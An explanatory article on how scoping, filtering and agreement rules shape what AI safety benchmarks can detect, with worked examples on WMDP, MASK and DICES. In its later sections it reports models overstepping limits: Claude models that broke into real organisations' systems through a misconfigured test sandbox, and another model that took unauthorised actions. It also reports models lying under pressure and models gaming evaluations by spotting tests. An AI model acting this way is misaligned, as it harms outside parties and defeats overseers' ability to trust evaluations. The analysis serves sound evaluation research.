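# How inclusion and exclusion rules limit what AI safety benchmarks can detect

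## What a construction rule does to a safety score

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI model behaves in unsafe ways, such as helping with fraud, producing hate speech or taking a harmful shortcut during a task. Researchers give every model the same test cases and score the responses by the same method so they can compare models. Developers cite the results in documents they publish with new models, and auditors and regulators increasingly use them as evidence.

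*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) treats a benchmark as two separable parts, a set of items and a scorer. Each item is a single test case, which can be a prompt, a question, or a task for an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools). The scorer turns a response into a safety score. It consists of a judge (usually another language model), the judge's instructions, and the threshold at which a response counts as unsafe. The result is usually an unsafe rate, the share of counted responses that the scorer judges unsafe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail proportion of this kind.

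A safety score depends as much on which items count as on the model being tested. A construction rule decides which items or responses count in a benchmark. For example, benchmark builders throw out prompts that reviewers could not agree on, cap the length of answers, delete near-copies and drop questions that most models get right. Most of these rules are sensible, but each can also remove cases on which a model would have behaved badly, and the published score doesn't show that those cases are missing.

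### From scope to revision

Suppose a team wants to measure how often chatbots help people who ask for help with fraud. It first sets a scope by deciding which frauds and languages to cover, and whether to test single questions or long conversations. The scope fixes the target population, which is all the cases that a claim based on the benchmark should cover. Here, that means every request within the scope that a user might send. Nobody can list them all, so the team collects 10,000 prompts from chat logs, forums, older benchmarks and its own writing. These prompts are the candidate pool. The team then keeps only the prompts that two reviewers agree are requests for help with fraud. If the reviewers disagree on 3,000, the kept set has 7,000 items and the excluded set has 3,000. The team runs the models on the kept set, applies the scorer and publishes the results.

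Later revision could change the items again, but it may be uncommon. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Only one updated his benchmark regularly, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because public prompts soon end up in training data. The other four had changed nothing since publication and had no plans to. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it largely through their own networks. Still, a kept set that never changes becomes less representative of its target population, because users keep finding new ways around safeguards.

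Cases go missing at two points in this sequence. Some never reach the candidate pool, because nobody thought of them or because they came in a language the team does not read. Survey researchers call this coverage error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech and so produces precise but incomplete estimates. Other cases reach the pool, but a filter removes them. Builders can count the items a filter removed and, if they saved the files, run a model on them later. For cases that never entered the pool, they usually have neither a count nor an example and can at best describe the omission in words. Yu and colleagues found that 34% of safety benchmarks named the risks they did not cover.

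For benchmarks in general, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the broader set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the second estimate must account for chance in which items were included. That adjustment works only if the items resemble a sample drawn from the broader set. By this reasoning, a team that removes every contested prompt can generalize its results only to other uncontested prompts.

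### Fixed rules, model-based rules and human review

In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Justin Li (2026) sorts construction rules by what makes the decision. A rule is fixed if its outcome doesn't depend on any model's answers, as with a length limit or a minimum number of ratings per item. The builders of HarmEval, one of the benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied, filtered their prompts with an automatic toxicity classifier, using a cut-off of 0.7. That rule is also fixed, even though software made the decision, because the classifier rated the prompts themselves and no model had to answer them.

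A model-based rule keeps or removes an item according to how a chosen set of models, called the panel, answered it. For example, MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge rather than safety, dropped questions that more than four of the eight models in its panel answered correctly. Human review belongs to neither class, because people read each item and decide whether to keep it.

The classes matter because they differ in what an outsider can check. Anyone with the candidate pool can rerun a fixed rule and get the same items. The result of a model-based rule depends on which models are on the panel, and Justin Li shows that, on capability benchmarks, selection by a panel can lower its members' scores by a few points. Human review depends on the reviewers and their instructions, and a second group may well choose different items.

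### Why builders remove items

Unreliable labels are the most obvious reason to filter. If an item's label is wrong, a model can lose marks for behaving well. Safety labels are especially hard to agree on. Li and colleagues interviewed a developer working on mental health who held repeated training sessions and several rounds of annotation to get experts to agree on what counted as harm.

Cost is another reason to exclude items. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites access fees of up to $9,337 to run one language model through HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. Open-ended tasks add the wages of human graders. Redundant items waste part of that budget and distort the average, since fifty rewordings of one request for a phishing email count that request fifty times.

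A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model scores so close to the top that the remaining differences are too small to separate them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, report a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. Removing the easy items spreads the scores out again.

These aims can conflict. Messing examined 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. About 94% were plainly safe, and most of the variation was in the other 6%, borderline cases where judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. A team that removed contested items to get clean labels would therefore remove the items on which scores differ and push its benchmark closer to the ceiling it wanted to avoid.

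### Whether the kept items still measure the harm

The deeper worry about any filter is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (such as harmlessness), a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon based on the score. The items are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items, so how builders choose them affects whether the claim holds. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, most of them capability tests, and found that 46.2% included at least some items selected by stated criteria and 17.1% included at least some drawn at random.

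A filter can change what a benchmark measures without changing its name. HarmEval's toxicity cut-off favours prompts in abusive language. It is likely to exclude a polite, well-phrased request for the same dangerous information, even though a model may be more willing to answer that version. The filter may also make the unsafe rate more sensitive to the choice of scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran every combination of items and scorers from five safety benchmarks on 13 open models and measured how much the unsafe rate varied when only the scorer changed. It varied most on HarmEval's items, with an average standard deviation of 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. For StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose builders had selected for specific, answerable requests, the figures were 0.107 and 0.108. The prompt sets differ in other ways too, so the filter may not account for the whole gap.

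The same experiment includes a direct but exploratory test of construct validity. If two benchmarks both measure privacy harm, their privacy rankings of models should agree with each other more than either agrees with the same benchmark's rankings for unrelated harms. Privacy failed this test, with an average rank correlation of 0.290 between benchmarks and 0.685 across harms within a benchmark. Four of the ten categories passed, including fraud, which passed narrowly (0.842 against 0.813). All five benchmarks drew their categories from the usage policies of the major AI companies, but these results suggest that a shared category label is weak evidence that the items under it test the same thing.

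### The exclusion identity

How far can a filter move a score? The answer starts from a weighted average. Write W for the excluded share, the fraction of a named starting set that a rule removes. Then, for that starting set:

overall unsafe rate = (1 − W) × rate on the kept set + W × rate on the excluded set

In the fraud example, the starting set is the pool of 10,000 candidates and the filter removed 3,000, so W is 0.3. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 1% of the 7,000 kept items, which is 70 responses. If it would respond safely to every excluded item, its unsafe rate over the full pool is 70 in 10,000, or 0.7%. If it would respond unsafely to every excluded item, the rate is 3,070 in 10,000, or 30.7%. The result on the kept items is consistent with any rate between these two.

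That range is always W wide, here 30 percentage points, and testing more items of the kept kind does not narrow it. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 70 failures in 7,000 items is roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. It includes the uncertainty from sampling but not the uncertainty from exclusion, which could be far larger in this case.

Neither end of the range is likely, but even a moderate unsafe rate of 5% on the excluded items would bring the overall rate to 2.2%, more than double the published figure. If reviewers removed the items because they disagreed about what counts as unsafe, the excluded set has no single unsafe rate until somebody decides whose judgement to use.

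The starting set needs to be specified because W and the possible range depend on it. Suppose the pool of 10,000 represents only 60% of the target population because the team never collected requests in some languages. The kept items then represent 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the target, so W becomes 0.58 and the possible range runs from 0.42% to 58.42%. In practice, hardly anyone knows what share of the target population the pool represents, so builders can report W for a filter but seldom for a scope.

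### When a filter reverses a comparison

Many uses of a benchmark only require knowing whether model A is safer than model B. The same weighted average applies to the difference between their unsafe rates. Suppose W is still 0.3 and A's unsafe rate is 2 points lower than B's on the kept set. That difference contributes 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points to the overall comparison in A's favor. B cancels this lead if its unsafe rate on the excluded set is 1.4 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 4.67 points lower than A's, and B is safer overall if the gap is larger. For example, if the unsafe rates are 1% for A and 3% for B on the kept items, and 10% for A and 5% for B on the excluded items, A's overall rate is 3.7% and B's is 3.6%.

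Justin Li states the condition as a break-even threshold, c\* = |Δ| ÷ W, where Δ is the difference between the two models on the kept set. For the example this gives 2 ÷ 0.3 = 6.67 points. The figure is larger than 4.67 because it measures something else, namely how far the comparison has to shift between the kept and the excluded set. From a 2-point lead for A to a 4.67-point lead for B is a shift of 6.67. Both thresholds fall quickly as a filter removes more:

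| Excluded share W | Possible overall unsafe rate if the kept rate is 1% | Lead B needs on the excluded set to cancel A's 2-point lead | Break-even shift c\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% to 10.9% | 18 points | 20 points |
| 0.3 | 0.7% to 30.7% | 4.67 points | 6.67 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5% to 50.5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 0.8 | 0.2% to 80.2% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |

The threshold is the size of shift that would overturn the result, and calculating it requires only W and the published difference. Finding out whether a shift that large exists takes scores on the excluded items.

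Justin Li got such scores for one capability benchmark, WN18RR, which tests how well a model predicts missing links in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For each query the model ranks a list of candidate answers, from which the benchmark's construction had removed 63% on average. On the kept candidates, a model called DistMult led another, ConvE, by 0.0057 in AUC, the share of wrong candidates that a model ranks below the right one. The break-even shift was 0.0090 and the actual shift was 0.0253, so ConvE led on the full list. This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and it disappeared when Li weighted the excluded words to match the kept ones in number of links. The example shows that a reversal can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how common reversals are in safety benchmarks.

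For some metrics there is no threshold to compute. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the right answer in the model's list, and Hits@k records whether the right answer appears among the top k. When a rule removes candidates from within each query, neither metric's value on the full list is an average of its values on the kept and excluded candidates. Li gives a two-query counterexample in which model A has a higher mean reciprocal rank than model B on the kept candidates and on the excluded candidates, but a lower one on the full list. Model A ranks one excluded wrong answer above the right one in the first query, and one kept wrong answer above it in the second. On either set alone, the right answer comes first in one query and second in the other, for a mean of 3/4. On the full list it comes second both times, for a mean of 1/2. Model B gets one query entirely right and in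 the other ranks two kept and two excluded wrong answers above the right one, so it scores 2/3 on each set and 3/5 on the full list.

The problem arises only when a rule removes candidates within a query. When a rule removes whole items, the identity holds for any metric that averages over items, including reciprocal rank, Hits@k, and the unsafe rate when each item has one judged response.

### Why reweighting cannot bring excluded cases back

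Survey statisticians typically correct for samples that over-represent some groups by giving more weight to the under-represented cases. In the usual form, described by Kawano and colleagues, each item's weight is one divided by its probability of selection, so an item with a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four items. The method gives unbiased estimates provided that every item in the population had a known chance of selection above zero.

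Safety researchers can usefully apply weights where that condition roughly holds. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse in each category by how common the category is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, did not refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts in one benchmark. Such prompts make up about 5 in 10,000 real queries, so the adjusted figure is around 1 in 100,000. The adjustment is possible because the benchmark contains self-harm prompts, and its accuracy depends on how closely they resemble the ones people send.

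A fixed rule breaks the condition. Every item over the length limit had a selection probability of zero, so its weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined. Making the longest surviving prompts count ten times as much yields a more confident estimate for prompts just under the limit. To apply that estimate to prompts over the limit, an analyst has to assume that they behave like the longest ones kept, and the kept set can't be used to test that assumption.

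Even milder selection biases a score when nobody corrects for it. Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had rated their satisfaction with every model response, so the true average was known. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. Correct weights could have fixed the estimate because every response had some chance of selection. When a rule excludes items with certainty, the remedy is instead to draw a random sample of the excluded items and run the models on it.

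## Setting the scope and collecting candidate items

Sampling the excluded items works only if someone collected them. Before any filter runs, a team has chosen which risks to test, where to find items, which languages to accept, how long a conversation can be and what a model can access during the test. Cases outside those limits never enter the candidate pool and may well be the largest group of exclusions in most benchmarks.

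### Which risks get tested

Most benchmark builders test for harms they can already describe. Yu and colleagues measured how strong this tendency is in a review of 210 safety benchmarks. They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness, along with preprints, for English-language papers that had "benchmark" and a safety term such as "alignment", "bias" or "red teaming" in the title or abstract. They coded the papers in batches and stopped finding new practices after about 160 benchmarks, then continued to 210 as a check. One author coded each benchmark and another cross-checked the coding.

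To classify the risks, they asked whether the people who build safety tests are aware of a risk and whether anyone understands it well:

| What the builders look for | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented risks with established tests | 170 | Toxic text in response to standard prompts |
| Risks that researchers expect but don't fully understand | 33 | New jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) found by automated search |
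| Problems well understood in other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 | Failures when real data differ from training data |
| Wholly unforeseen behaviour | 2 | Herding among AI agents that interact |

The 170 benchmarks of documented risks, 81% of the total, are unlikely to reveal a failure that nobody has described yet. Suppose a new model tends to flatter users into bad financial decisions. A benchmark of toxic prompts has no items that would elicit this behavior and no way to score it, so the model could get a perfect score.

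The two exceptions used more open-ended methods. In one, researchers had language models write the test questions and found behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the other, LLMArena, researchers let several models interact and saw them copy one another.

It's debatable whether benchmarks should be used to search for unexpected behavior. A benchmark needs fixed items and a fixed scorer so that researchers can compare models, while a search for unexpected behavior has to leave both open. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this tension but argue that safety benchmarks should attempt the search anyway, because undiscovered failures can cause harm. The low count may also partly reflect their search terms. Researchers who probe a model for unexpected behavior don't necessarily call the result a benchmark, and a paper without that word in its title or abstract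 could not enter the review. Coding until no new patterns appear is a good way to find out which practices exist, but it does not produce a random sample, so the 81% describes these 210 benchmarks better than it describes the whole field.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, and the true number may be lower. Yu and colleagues' examples include data contamination (test items leaking into training data), which is a weakness of the method rather than a harm that the benchmark fails to cover.

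AIR-Bench 2024, another benchmark in the review, does much better. It took its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, then checked three earlier benchmarks against the resulting list. The most comprehensive of the three covered 71% of the most detailed categories. The gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups. Outsiders can check a comparison like this, although 71% of categories could be far more or far less than 71% of actual cases. The list also can't include a risk that no regulator or company has written down.

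### Where the items come from

Once a team has settled on the risks, the quickest way to get items is to take them from an existing dataset, which Bean and colleagues call convenience sampling. They reviewed 445 benchmarks, most of which test capabilities, and report that 12.3% used only readily available datasets and another 27.0% used them in part. Elsewhere they give 27.0% as the overall figure, so the total is either 27.0% or 39.3%.

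Their example of the danger is AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark that reuses AIME problems inherits those numbers, and its scores would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. A team that didn't know the exam's history could easily miss this exclusion, because it came with the source problems and nobody chose it for the benchmark.

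Builders of safety benchmarks reuse data even more often. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviews 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. If an early dataset contains only short, blunt requests, later benchmarks that draw on it will have the same gap. Good results on four such benchmarks are then closer to the evidence from one test than from four independent ones.

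New items also have problems. People, usually the researchers themselves, wrote about half of the 144 datasets by hand. Another 26 came from templates, in which a program fills gaps in a sentence with different words. Of the 102 datasets published since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of text from language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. Very few contained natural conversations between users and models.

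Researchers tend to write prompts in which the danger is easy to see. A typical self-harm item might state the intention in its first sentence. A real user might instead send a long message about losing a job and mention halfway through that they have stopped eating and given away their dog. A model that gives cheerful career advice and ignores these warning signs has failed badly, but a benchmark made of one-line requests cannot detect this failure.

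Röttger and colleagues' own inclusion rules limit what their review can show. They accepted only text datasets that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data. They left out images, audio and datasets for models that write code. AI companies hold large numbers of real conversations and may have built tests from them that they can't publish for privacy reasons. The shortage of natural conversations is therefore a finding about open datasets, the ones outside researchers can use.

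### Languages and conversation length

Of the 144 datasets, 113 are only in English and ten are only in Chinese. There is one each in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The other 16 combine English with at least one more language. None of the 113 English-only datasets would detect that a model refuses to explain a scam in English but explains it in Bengali.

Röttger and colleagues may have overestimated this gap somewhat, because their search methods made datasets that circulate mainly in other languages easier to miss. They began with 44 datasets they knew of, added 51 that people suggested after seeing the project on Twitter and Reddit, and found the last 49 by following references. Still, 113 of 144 is a large majority, and they would have to have missed many datasets for that to change.

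Translating a benchmark into more languages only partly widens what it can detect. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its creators translated the test cases automatically from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages. A translated item can test whether a model's refusals carry over from English to another language, but not whether the model recognises a slur, a coded insult or a type of fraud that exists only in that language, because no English author would have written the item.

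Many benchmarks also limit conversation length. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks, or 68%, use single-turn tests, in which the model receives one message and gives one reply. These tests are easy to run, score and repeat, but they cannot detect a model that gradually gives in to a harmful request. For example, a user who wants help stalking a former partner might first ask how location sharing works, then how to turn it on without a notification, and only later make the purpose clear. A model that refuses the full request in a single message may still supply every part of it over ten messages.

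Longer tests can have a similar weakness if the user's side of the conversation is fixed in advance. Yu and colleagues report that 186 of the benchmarks use a fixed dataset. A scripted user sends the same next message whatever the model replies. Real users adjust to the replies, and someone trying to get around a safeguard will rephrase a request until one version works.

### WMDP and the knowledge it leaves out

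Most of the gaps described so far come from habit, cost or convenience, but some benchmark builders exclude material on purpose and explain why. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) was meant to be a public test of whether a model knows things that would help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. The obvious questions for such a test are also the most dangerous to publish, because a list of them with correct answers would help an attacker.

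Their solution was to test proxies. They divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general knowledge, such as what ransomware is, and the highest is directly dangerous material, such as instructions for making smallpox. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, tests the level in between. Its first release had 4,157 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The questions stand in for the most dangerous knowledge in one of three ways:

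- Some cover a precursor. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible comes before the design of new ones, so a model that knows nothing about the first probably can't help much with the second.
- Others cover a neighbour. In chemistry, the same topic can include both harmless and very harmful questions, so the authors chose ones close to the boundary.
- The rest cover a component. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can test one of these without describing the whole weapon.

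The team then immediately dropped any remaining questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Lawyers advised on whether publication would comply with US export controls. The team limited questions about how an attacker might release a pandemic pathogen to those drawn from historical cases, so the benchmark covers that stage of an attack only thinly.

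In April 2024, the team also removed some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse, and some cybersecurity questions because their length made testing difficult, according to the project's update notes as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

As a result, no WMDP question can show directly that a model knows the most dangerous facts. The questions also can't show whether a model could plan and carry out an attack, because they are all multiple choice with four options. Li, Pan and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon. They don't accept the reverse, because a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts it knows, and it may have picked some answers by a shortcut.

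The claim about low scores depends on how well the proxies track the knowledge they replace. The team could test this because it had kept 122 biology questions that it removed as too sensitive. The researchers applied unlearning, further training meant to erase chosen knowledge, to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The model's accuracy on the public biology questions fell from about 65% to near the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the 122 private questions was similar to its public score both before and after unlearning.

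Keeping the excluded items and running a model on them is good practice, and few teams do it. The exclusion identity also shows that these removals could not have changed the biology score by much. The first release had 1,520 biology questions, so adding back the 122 gives 1,642 and an excluded share W of about 7%. A model's accuracy on the full set would therefore lie within a range about 7 points wide, whatever its accuracy on the private questions.

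This is weaker evidence that WMDP is a good proxy for the most hazardous knowledge in general. Somebody wrote the 122 questions before deciding they were too sensitive, and the worst material presumably never became a question. The unlearning method was also imprecise. Li, Pan and colleagues report that it damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology too, so scores on both sets may have fallen because the model lost much of the subject. A more precise method might remove only the knowledge WMDP tests and leave the more dangerous knowledge intact. The model would then get a low score without being any safer, and this becomes more likely if developers train models specifically to do badly on the public questions.

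### MASK and the lies it leaves out

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure whether models lie under pressure. It excluded cases where it would be hard to tell whether a model had lied, and did not exclude any for being dangerous.

The MASK benchmark defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made with the intention that someone else will believe it. Each test puts a model in a role or other situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as having to defend an organisation's false claim. The test then asks the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and repeats the question to check that the answer is stable. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, the statement counts as a lie. The benchmark has 1,500 examples,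 of which 500 are private.

This method requires a clear statement to compare with a clear belief, which explains several of the exclusions. Ren and colleagues test only explicit falsehoods and leave out lies of omission. If a model helps sell a used car by describing it accurately but never mentions that the brakes have failed, it has said nothing that contradicts its beliefs. To count this as deception, a scorer would need a standard for what the model should have disclosed, and people would disagree about that standard much more than about a poverty rate.

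They also avoid opinions and widely debated facts, because these have no agreed answer. This leaves out a familiar kind of dishonesty, in which a model tells one user that rent control works and another that it doesn't, depending on what each seems to want to hear.

The benchmark excludes obvious fiction because a false statement in a story deceives nobody. A prompt that asks the model to say the Moon is made of cheese would produce a false sentence but not a lie. For a similar reason, the benchmark avoids names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company", which suggest to a model that it is taking a test and that nobody will act on its answer. These rules probably make the measurement more accurate, but a benchmark that avoids fictional settings will miss some relevant cases. For example, a model might invent a medical fact during a role-play and stick to it when the user steps out of the story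 and asks whether it is true.

Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim recent evidence has overturned an accepted fact, because the model may believe the claim, and a false statement would then be an honest mistake. But people who want a model to spread false claims may well give it fake evidence, and MASK does not test how a model behaves in that situation.

Because MASK excludes omissions, it probably makes models look more honest than they are. It could also mislead developers over time. If training taught a model to leave out awkward facts instead of stating falsehoods, its score would improve while its users remained just as misinformed.

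Another rule biases the results in the opposite direction. The team used an AI model to check each pressure prompt against a list of criteria, including whether it actually produced a deceptive response, and excluded or rewrote the prompts that failed. Among ten leading models from early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Because the prompts had to be good at producing lies, these figures are useful for comparing models under pressure but are a poor guide to how often a model lies in ordinary use. The two biases do not necessarily cancel out, because the first rule leaves out a type of deception entirely, while the second affects the measured rate of the remaining type.

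### Closed test environments

When the model is an agent, setting the scope also means deciding which computers, accounts and networks it can reach. Testers usually choose a sandbox, a system isolated from the outside world, mainly so that an agent that does something destructive harms nobody. Isolation also gives every model the same conditions and lets testers switch off safeguards to see what a model can do.

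A closed environment is a scope rule because it determines whom the agent can affect. A sandbox can contain a simulated company but not a real one, so the benchmark cannot test what an agent does when it comes across a stranger's real system.

An accident in 2026 showed what such a rule can hide. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been testing their hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic does not tell the model which method to use. It told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into a different real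 organisation's systems each time. TechSpot identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research system.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) judged the models' behaviour in these incidents misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

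These tests measured capability, not safety, so breaking into the target would have counted as a success if the sandbox had worked as planned. The same actions were harmful only because the target was real. A correctly isolated test could not have distinguished a model that stops when it notices signs of a real victim from one that carries on, because there would have been no such signs. The misconfiguration accidentally created a kind of item that the testers had not included, in which the model has good evidence that its instructions are wrong about its environment.

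It also revealed some good behaviour, which a sandbox would have hidden too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic describing the behaviour it most wants to see as "recognizing that a target is real and stopping without being prompted". This did happen, but it was the exception.

The case does not show how often models behave this way. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and TechSpot reports that they involved six of those runs, or about 4 in 100,000. That is not a reliable rate of unsafe behavior, because in most of the runs the model may never have come across a real system, and a run in which it had no chance to attack one is not evidence of restraint. The rate should be calculated only from runs in which a model reached a real system and had to decide what to do,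 and there could be very few of these. Anthropic warned that the incidents were isolated and not part of a controlled comparison.

It also does not show that sandboxes fail to contain models, because the connection was open by mistake and the models did not have to defeat a properly isolated system to get out. It is also weak evidence about the versions that the public uses, because Anthropic had followed standard practice for this kind of test and switched off the cyber safeguards that it includes in released models.

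It is harder to tell what the models would have done without the false instruction. They had been told that everything was simulated, and a person in the same position might also have dismissed a few odd details. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. A misconfiguration can't explain those actions, since the access was intended. But the incident doesn't settle the question, because intended access alone doesn't show whether the model believed that its targets were real.

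An open environment lets testers see behaviour that a sandbox rules out, but it puts outsiders at risk. As a compromise, testers can fill a sandbox with evidence that the targets are real, but this works only if the model believes the evidence. Suppose a new model attacks less often in such a sandbox than its predecessor did, but also remarks more often that it must be in a test. It may be more careful with other people's systems, or it may be better at recognising a test. Until researchers can tell which explanation is right, a good result in a sandbox is evidence only of how a model treats targets that it may believe are simulated.

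## Removing ambiguous and contested items

After collecting candidate items, a team usually asks people to label them, and the labels often conflict. One rater may consider a request for a lock-picking tutorial harmful because it could help a burglar, while another considers it harmless because lock-picking is a hobby. Many teams delete such items. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but leaves fewer items that test a model's judgement.

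### How an agreement filter works

Several raters label each item independently. The team keeps an item only if enough of them choose the same label, such as at least four out of five. That label becomes the official one, and the published data typically omits any dissenting votes.

Five people are a small sample, so which items survive depends partly on chance. Suppose 90% of all potential raters would call a prompt unsafe. The chance that all five sampled raters say "unsafe" is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance that exactly four do is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 33%. Including the tiny chance that at least four say "safe", the prompt survives about 92% of the time. The same calculation gives 56% for a prompt that 70% of people would call unsafe, and 38% for one that splits people evenly.

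| Share of people who would call the item unsafe | Survives a four-of-five rule | Survives a five-of-five rule | Survives a 16-of-20 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 59% | 96% |
| 70% | 56% | 17% | 24% |
| 50% | 38% | 6% | 1% |

The four-of-five rule, which keeps an item only if at least four of five annotators agree on its label, removes most evenly split items but keeps more than a third of them. About half of those kept are labeled "unsafe" and half "safe", purely by chance. Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts, and the share of annotators who would agree on the label is 90% for 600 of them, 70% for 200 and 50% for 200. The filter keeps about 738 prompts, including 75 of the evenly split ones. Evenly split prompts therefore fall from 20% of the pool to about 10% of the kept set, so a model that handles contested requests badly will lose few marks for it. Some of the marks it does lose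 will be undeserved, because the labels on those 75 prompts are arbitrary.

Requiring all five raters to agree removes nearly all the evenly split items, but also 41% of those on which nine people in ten agree. Adding raters while keeping the 80% threshold works much better (last column) but costs four times as much. All these figures assume that raters judge independently and that the team draws them at random from the people whose views matter. Five students from one course may agree on items that would divide the public, so more contested items would stay in the benchmark.

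### Why raters disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three sources of disagreement between raters. Raters may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly. The safety policy may be unclear, for example if it bans offensive language without saying whether a history lesson may quote a slur. Or raters may understand the policy but hold different values. A team can fix rater error with better instructions and an unclear policy by rewriting it, but if values differ, it has to decide whose judgement to use. An agreement filter deletes the item in all three cases, so the team doesn't learn why the raters disagreed.

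To tell these sources apart, Oesterling and colleagues inferred each rater's reasons from the labels alone, since people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Software first tagged each text with the concepts it contained, such as weapons. For each rater, the researchers then fitted a short set of rules that predicted the rater's labels from these concepts. If one rater's rules include weapons and another's don't, the two probably treat weapons differently. In tests on AI raters, the rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels, so they are a useful but incomplete account of how a rater decides.

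The researchers applied this method to DICES, a dataset designed to preserve disagreement. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had collected conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A typical safety dataset has three to five raters per conversation, but one DICES set of 350 conversations has 123 raters for each, or 104 after the team removed people who had rushed or given every conversation the same label. They recruited roughly equal numbers of raters across age and ethnic groups and published every individual rating with the rater's demographic details.

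Oesterling and colleagues found examples of all three sources in this set:

- **Rater error.** The task was to judge the chatbot's last reply, but some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had been offensive, even when the reply was harmless.
- **Unclear policy.** Some raters wanted the chatbot to refuse or correct an offensive user and marked it down for changing the subject. Others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The expert labels treated both replies as safe, but the policy did not address either case.
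- **Differing values.** A user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot responded kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters viewed this as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

In the flat-Earth case, the chatbot also changes the subject, as in the example of unclear policy. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurry, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Their count of rater errors may also be too high, because they describe the data as having 123 ratings per conversation, which would include ratings from the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work.

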